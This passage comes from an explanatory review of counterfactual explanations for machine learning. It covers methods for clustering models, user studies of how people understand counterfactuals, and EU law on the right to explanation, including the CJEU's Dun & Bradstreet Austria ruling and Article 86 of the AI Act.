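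VoICE minimises squared distance, so its closest counterfactuals changed nearly every feature. A sparser version first lets only the most heavily weighted feature change, then the top two, and so on until it finds a counterfactual. On average, it needed 1.8 of the four features on Iris and 3.9 of the 30 on Breast Cancer. It follows a single ranking, so it can miss a smaller combination of lower-ranked features.

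Fixing features can make a counterfactual impossible. With a random three quarters of the features fixed, the sparse version found counterfactuals for 89% of cases on Breast Cancer but only 24% on Iris.

The weights can also make counterfactuals less informative. On the German Credit data, the weighting method gave all the weight to one indicator of credit history. The groups then depended on that indicator alone, so a counterfactual could show little about how customers differed in other ways.

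### Groups with curved or irregular boundaries

Gaussian clustering describes each group by a bell-shaped density with its own centre and spread, and assigns each case to the group whose density, weighted by the group's size, is highest at that point. The boundaries between groups can be curved. Vardakas and colleagues find the nearest boundary point by solving an equation with one unknown, which takes almost no computing time.

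The nearest counterfactual can be further from the target group's average than the starting point is. Suppose there is one feature and two groups of equal size, the first with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The second group has the higher density above 1.66, but also below −4.33, because its density falls more slowly. For a member of the first group at −2, the nearest counterfactual is therefore −4.33. The plausibility factor makes this worse. It requires the target group's density to be a certain multiple of the present group's, and on this side the ratio between them grows further out, so a larger factor moves the counterfactual to where members of either group are even rarer.

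Other groups have no useful centre. DBSCAN, a relative of HDBSCAN, counts how many cases lie within a radius r of each case. Cases with enough neighbours are core cases, and core cases within r of each other belong to the same group. Any other case joins a group if it is within r of a core case, and is otherwise treated as noise. The groups can have any shape, including a crescent.

*ExDBSCAN* (Matthews, Zimek and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to altered cases. The program moves the case in a straight line towards a core case of the target group and stops at distance r from it. If the nearest core case is 4 units away and r is 1.5, the case moves 2.5 units. Unlike the k-means methods, this can also show what would have put an isolated case in a group.

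To offer several counterfactuals, the program chooses a set of core cases with a low value of

Σ 1/D(qᵢ, qⱼ) + Σ d(x, qᵢ)²

The first sum penalises pairs of chosen core cases that are close together. D is the length of the shortest path between two core cases through the group's core cases, so the two tips of a crescent count as far apart even if the gap between them is small. The second sum penalises distance from the original case. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so the program adds one core case at a time. In tests, this gave the best set about nine times out of ten.

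On 30 datasets, all of ExDBSCAN's counterfactuals were valid, while BayCon's validity ranged from 0% to 93% and averaged 54%. ExDBSCAN's stopping rule guarantees validity, so even randomly chosen core cases gave 100%. Choosing the core cases carefully made the sets of counterfactuals more diverse and usually closer to the original case. The guarantee assumes that the groups stay fixed. Running DBSCAN again with the altered case included could give other cases enough neighbours to become core cases and merge two groups.

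For clustering algorithms with no rule for assigning new cases, another option is to train a classifier to imitate the groups and explain the classifier instead. *GALACTIC* (Fragkathoulas, Palpanas and colleagues, 2026) does this for time series. It requires the classifier to reproduce the existing groups almost perfectly, but makes no claim about the classifier's accuracy on series unlike those in the data. A counterfactual may be such a series, so it can change the classifier's answer without resembling the target group.

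GALACTIC can also summarise how a whole group differs from others. It selects a small set of changes that together move many of its members into other groups. This summary may be more useful to an analyst than thousands of separate explanations.

No user study seems to have tested counterfactuals for clustering, so it is still unclear whether any of these explanations help people understand the groups. Spagnol and colleagues list the lack of a user study as a limitation, and Matthews and colleagues considered one beyond the scope of their work. Vardakas and colleagues and Fawley and de Amorim also evaluated their methods only by computation.

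## What people gain from counterfactuals, and what the law asks

Someone who asks why a bank refused a loan usually wants to know why the bank did not approve it instead. In 2019, Tim Miller, drawing on the social sciences, and the psychologist Ruth Byrne made the psychological case for counterfactuals. They argued that people commonly explain events by contrast with what might have happened, so they should find counterfactual explanations easy to follow. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, cite research suggesting that children develop the ability to think counterfactually between the ages of five and twelve.

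*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) reports that Byrne also found people can draw different conclusions from a counterfactual than from a plain causal statement. But an explanation can suit the way people think and still teach them little about a model, and few researchers have tested what people gain. In a 2021 review of 100 studies of counterfactuals, Mark Keane and colleagues found that 21% included tests with people and only 7% used such tests to compare methods.

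### Experiments on understanding

Some of the clearest positive results come from *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl and colleagues, 2022), which tests counterfactual explanations in a game. Players feed plants to a pack of aliens without knowing which plants are nutritious, and the pack grows or shrinks depending on how good the combination is. At regular intervals, some players saw their past choices alongside choices that would have worked better. These players performed better than those who got no explanations, and found the system more usable.

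*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) used the same game and found that people learned more from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones. This counts against generators that sacrifice closeness for realism. However, the players had no experience of alien diets, so they could not recognise a realistic case as a loan applicant might.

Warren, Byrne and Keane (2023) ran two experiments with more than 330 participants. According to Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, counterfactuals helped people make more accurate predictions than causal explanations or no explanation did. People also found counterfactuals that changed only categorical features easier to interpret than those that changed both categorical and numerical ones.

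Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, found less benefit. They recruited 236 people online to estimate Dutch house prices with help from a random forest. Everyone saw ten features of each house and the model's predicted price. One group saw nothing else, while the others also saw SHAP values, a single counterfactual that would lower the predicted price by €50,000, or a range of values for each feature that would do the same.

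For the refused loan applicant, such ranges could be an income of 52 to 62, a debt of 4 to 8 and one to three years in the job. The bank would approve any combination of values within these ranges. A single counterfactual with an income of 52 does not show whether an income of 60 would also be enough.

In the first 20 tasks, the researchers measured how far each estimate was from the true price. The table compares each group's error with that of the group without explanations, on a standardised scale. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanation had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

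| Explanation | Difference in error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | −0.097 | 0.163 |
| Single counterfactual | −0.123 | 0.079 |
| Ranges | −0.164 | below 0.05 |

Only the ranges made a significant difference, and Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges are superior. The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from each other, however, so the study is good evidence that ranges can help but weak evidence that they help more than single counterfactuals.

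The error is also an imperfect measure of understanding, because people could get close to the true price by copying the model's prediction. In the next 20 tasks, they estimated both the true price and the model's prediction before seeing the prediction or any explanation. No group did significantly better than another, so there was no sign that the explanations had taught people how the model worked.

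For the last 30 houses, participants chose between the model's estimate and their own. The group that had seen ranges chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations, but only when all ten features were visible. Relying on the model was generally sensible, since people tended to make larger errors on their own. But the experiment did not vary the model's accuracy, so ranges might also lead people to rely on a bad model.

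In Cau and Spano (2025), *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, 288 people acted as loan officers. One group saw only the loan applications, and another also saw the model's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. Each of four more groups saw all of this and one kind of explanation. The counterfactual group saw three altered versions of each application, generated by DiCE, while the feature-based group saw a bar chart of SHAP values. After eight practice applications, everyone judged eight more, three of which the model had got wrong.

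Participants rated the counterfactuals as harder to understand than the feature-based explanations (p = 0.015). This exploratory comparison measured how easy the explanations seemed, not what people learned from them. The format may be partly responsible, because three altered applications, each with eleven features, take longer to read than one bar chart.

The counterfactual group may still have made better decisions. Its members were more accurate than people who saw only the applications, but the difference (p = 0.0149) missed the study's threshold of 0.01, which was set low because the study tested several hypotheses. A follow-up analysis suggests that most of the gain came from requests on which the model was wrong. If so, the counterfactuals, though harder to read, helped people notice bad predictions.

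### Why the results differ

The experiments gave people different tasks. In the alien game, each counterfactual showed players a better choice than one they had just made, which they could try in the next round. In the housing study, people already got much of what they needed from the model's prediction. Kuhl and colleagues contrast their result with an older experiment by Lim and colleagues, in which "what if" explanations gave no advantage. That experiment used features called A, B and C and predictions called a and b, while the alien game had a more engaging story and alternated between learning and testing.

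The number of features may matter too. A counterfactual that changes several of ten or eleven features gives a reader a lot to compare, and Warren and colleagues' results suggest that mixing numerical and categorical features makes the comparison harder.

Results also depend on whether researchers measure how well people understand a system or how they feel about it. Domnich and colleagues describe one study in which counterfactuals raised satisfaction and trust without significantly improving predictions, and another in which they improved comprehension but did not reliably raise trust. ACTER's explanations of a driving agent made people more confident but no better at preventing crashes.

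None of these experiments closely resembles the refused applicant's situation. The applicant gets an explanation of a single decision about their own life, so they have more reason than a paid participant to study it, but they have no practice rounds in which to learn from it.

### Do the usual measures match what people want?

Designers build generators to find close and sparse counterfactuals because they assume people prefer them. Choudhury and colleagues tested this by asking 20 online participants to imagine 20 loan refusals and choose between two ways to get each loan approved. In every pair, one option was closer by the usual distance, and the other was closer by a weighted distance that gave more weight to changes the researchers thought were harder to make.

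In 63.81% of cases, people chose the option that was closer by the usual distance, where guessing would give 50%. Choudhury and colleagues take this as evidence that proximity predicts preferences poorly, but it also means their own weights predicted them worse. Participants disagreed widely about which changes were hard. One said they would rather move from a private employer to a government job than ask for a smaller loan.

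The researchers then interviewed 41 people twice, for about an hour each time. In the first interview, each person chose between pairs of changes in 25 scenarios. From these choices, a Bradley–Terry model estimated how willing the person was to change each feature. It gives every feature a strength β, so that the probability of preferring to change feature i rather than feature j is

e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

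The weight of a feature is −β, so features that the person is reluctant to change count for more. The personal distance is then

Σ wᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ

Suppose the refused loan applicant finds it twice as hard to raise their income by a given fraction of its range as to reduce their debt by the same fraction of its range. If the ranges are 100 for income and 40 for debt, three changes that would lead to approval compare as follows.

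| Change | Rise in income | Usual distance | Personal distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 52 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Income 40 and debt 2 | 33% | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Income 36 and no debt | 20% | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The usual distance favours raising only income, but the personal distance favours clearing the debt.

In the second interview, participants chose between an option closer by the usual distance and one closer by their personal distance. They chose the latter 80.2% of the time. Many also had firm limits. One participant could not realistically increase their income by more than 20% without changing jobs. An applicant with the same limit could use only the last option in the table, which is the farthest by the usual distance.

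Choudhury and colleagues combined these findings in a model that first discards options beyond a person's limits and then picks the remaining one with the smallest personal distance. It predicted 27 of 32 choices correctly, but the choices came from the same interviews that had inspired the model. The applications were also imaginary and had only five features. People might choose differently if they had to carry out the changes.

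Even so, the rise from 63.81% to 80.2% supports asking applicants about their limits and preferences before running a generator. People chose targets with rounded numbers about as often as targets with exact ones.

Domnich and colleagues analysed data from 206 people, ten of whom they later excluded. The participants had rated 30 counterfactual explanations for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. The strongest predictors of satisfaction were feasibility, meaning whether a person could make the changes, and trust that the changes would bring the desired result. Completeness also mattered. The five ratings other than feasibility and trust still explained 58% of the variation in satisfaction on their own.

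These figures may partly reflect people's overall impressions of the explanations, since those who liked an explanation tended to rate it highly on most qualities. The study used people's ratings and did not calculate proximity or sparsity, so it cannot show directly how well those measures predict satisfaction. It does suggest that people care whether advice is practical and will work, which distance alone does not measure.

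Complexity seemed largely unrelated to the other ratings, which Domnich and colleagues take as a sign that more detail need not reduce satisfaction. But people more often gave low satisfaction ratings to explanations they found much too simple or much too complex, a pattern that a simple correlation can miss. Sparsity may therefore help up to a point, after which a shorter explanation starts to seem incomplete.

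### What the EU's highest court decided

Legal scholars had long disputed whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled that it does.

A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as too poor. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained her score properly. It had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it provided even suggested that her credit was very good. When she tried to enforce the ruling, a court in Vienna asked the EU court what the credit company had to disclose.

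The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. The EU court held that this gives them a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show them which of their data the system used. Providing a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough.

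In paragraph 62, the Court of Justice comes close to describing a counterfactual. It says the Vienna court could find that, for profiling like this, it is enough to tell the woman how far different personal data would have changed the result. The Court of Justice accepts this kind of explanation as a possible way to comply, but does not require it. It also does not specify which changes a company should report or how to choose them.

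A single counterfactual might not meet the Court of Justice of the European Union's other requirements, because it omits any data that would not have to change. A lender could add a full list of the data it used. The court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which does not bind the court, adds that people must be able to understand how the system used their data.

The court also limited the use of trade secrets as a defence. A company that believes an explanation would reveal protected information must give that information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. EU law does not allow a national rule, such as Austria's, that generally denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

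### The AI Act's right to explanation

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, a person can also ask for a clear explanation of a system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right covers decisions that use certain high-risk systems and significantly harm the person's health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so the GDPR remains the main route for someone refused a loan by a fully automated system.

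It is unclear whether people can already use Article 86. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

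*Digital Omnibus AI*, by another law firm, SRD Rechtsanwälte, stresses that the Act still generally applies from 2 August 2026 and that the amendment delays only particular obligations and types of system. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main requirements for high-risk systems, so it may already apply. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the delay may also apply to the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A loan applicant therefore cannot safely rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

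### Advice is not evidence of a mistake

The EU court said that the main purpose of the GDPR's right to an explanation is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it. Helping people contest decisions was also one of Wachter and colleagues' three aims for counterfactuals. Huang and Grote argue, however, that the usual kind of counterfactual often does little to help people contest a decision.

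They define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information need only show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. Telling an applicant to earn £22,000 more does not meet even this standard, because that advice is based on the assumption that the bank's decision was correct. If the decision was wrong, the bank should correct it without asking the applicant to change anything.

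Advice and challenges also tend to depend on different features. A person can act on advice about income or experience, but the strongest grounds for a challenge often concern features they cannot change, such as race or age. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a rejected job applicant named Kenji would have been hired if he had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. A generator that returns only the smallest change might report the first fact and omit the second. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the second even if it is not the smallest change.

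Checking for discrimination can take many counterfactuals. A decision might have stayed the same if the applicant had been white, or if the applicant had been a man, but changed if the applicant had been a white man. With five yes-or-no features that the law forbids an employer to use, there are 31 combinations of changes to check. An employer could also disclose only the counterfactuals that don't reveal discrimination.

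A counterfactual alone is sometimes not enough to prove discrimination. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, brought a discrimination case after employers rejected him for low-skill service jobs on the basis of personality tests. It would help his case to show that he would have been interviewed if his test result had been better. But he would also have to show that his illness had lowered the result and was not relevant to the work.

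Counterfactuals can also fail to reveal simple errors in the data. If an applicant's income was mistyped, a counterfactual about income can alert them to the error, but one about years in the job cannot. Huang and Grote consider it easier and more reliable to show applicants their records and ask them to check for mistakes. The EU court noted that the GDPR gives people a separate right to check that their data are correct.

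For other kinds of error, Huang and Grote propose letting people test their own counterfactuals on the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. Kenji could then ask directly about race instead of waiting for a generated counterfactual to include it. Institutions would have to limit the number of questions, because the answers could reveal the model or private data, so people might still miss the evidence they need. Case workers would also cost money, and Huang and Grote leave open how much an institution should have to spend.
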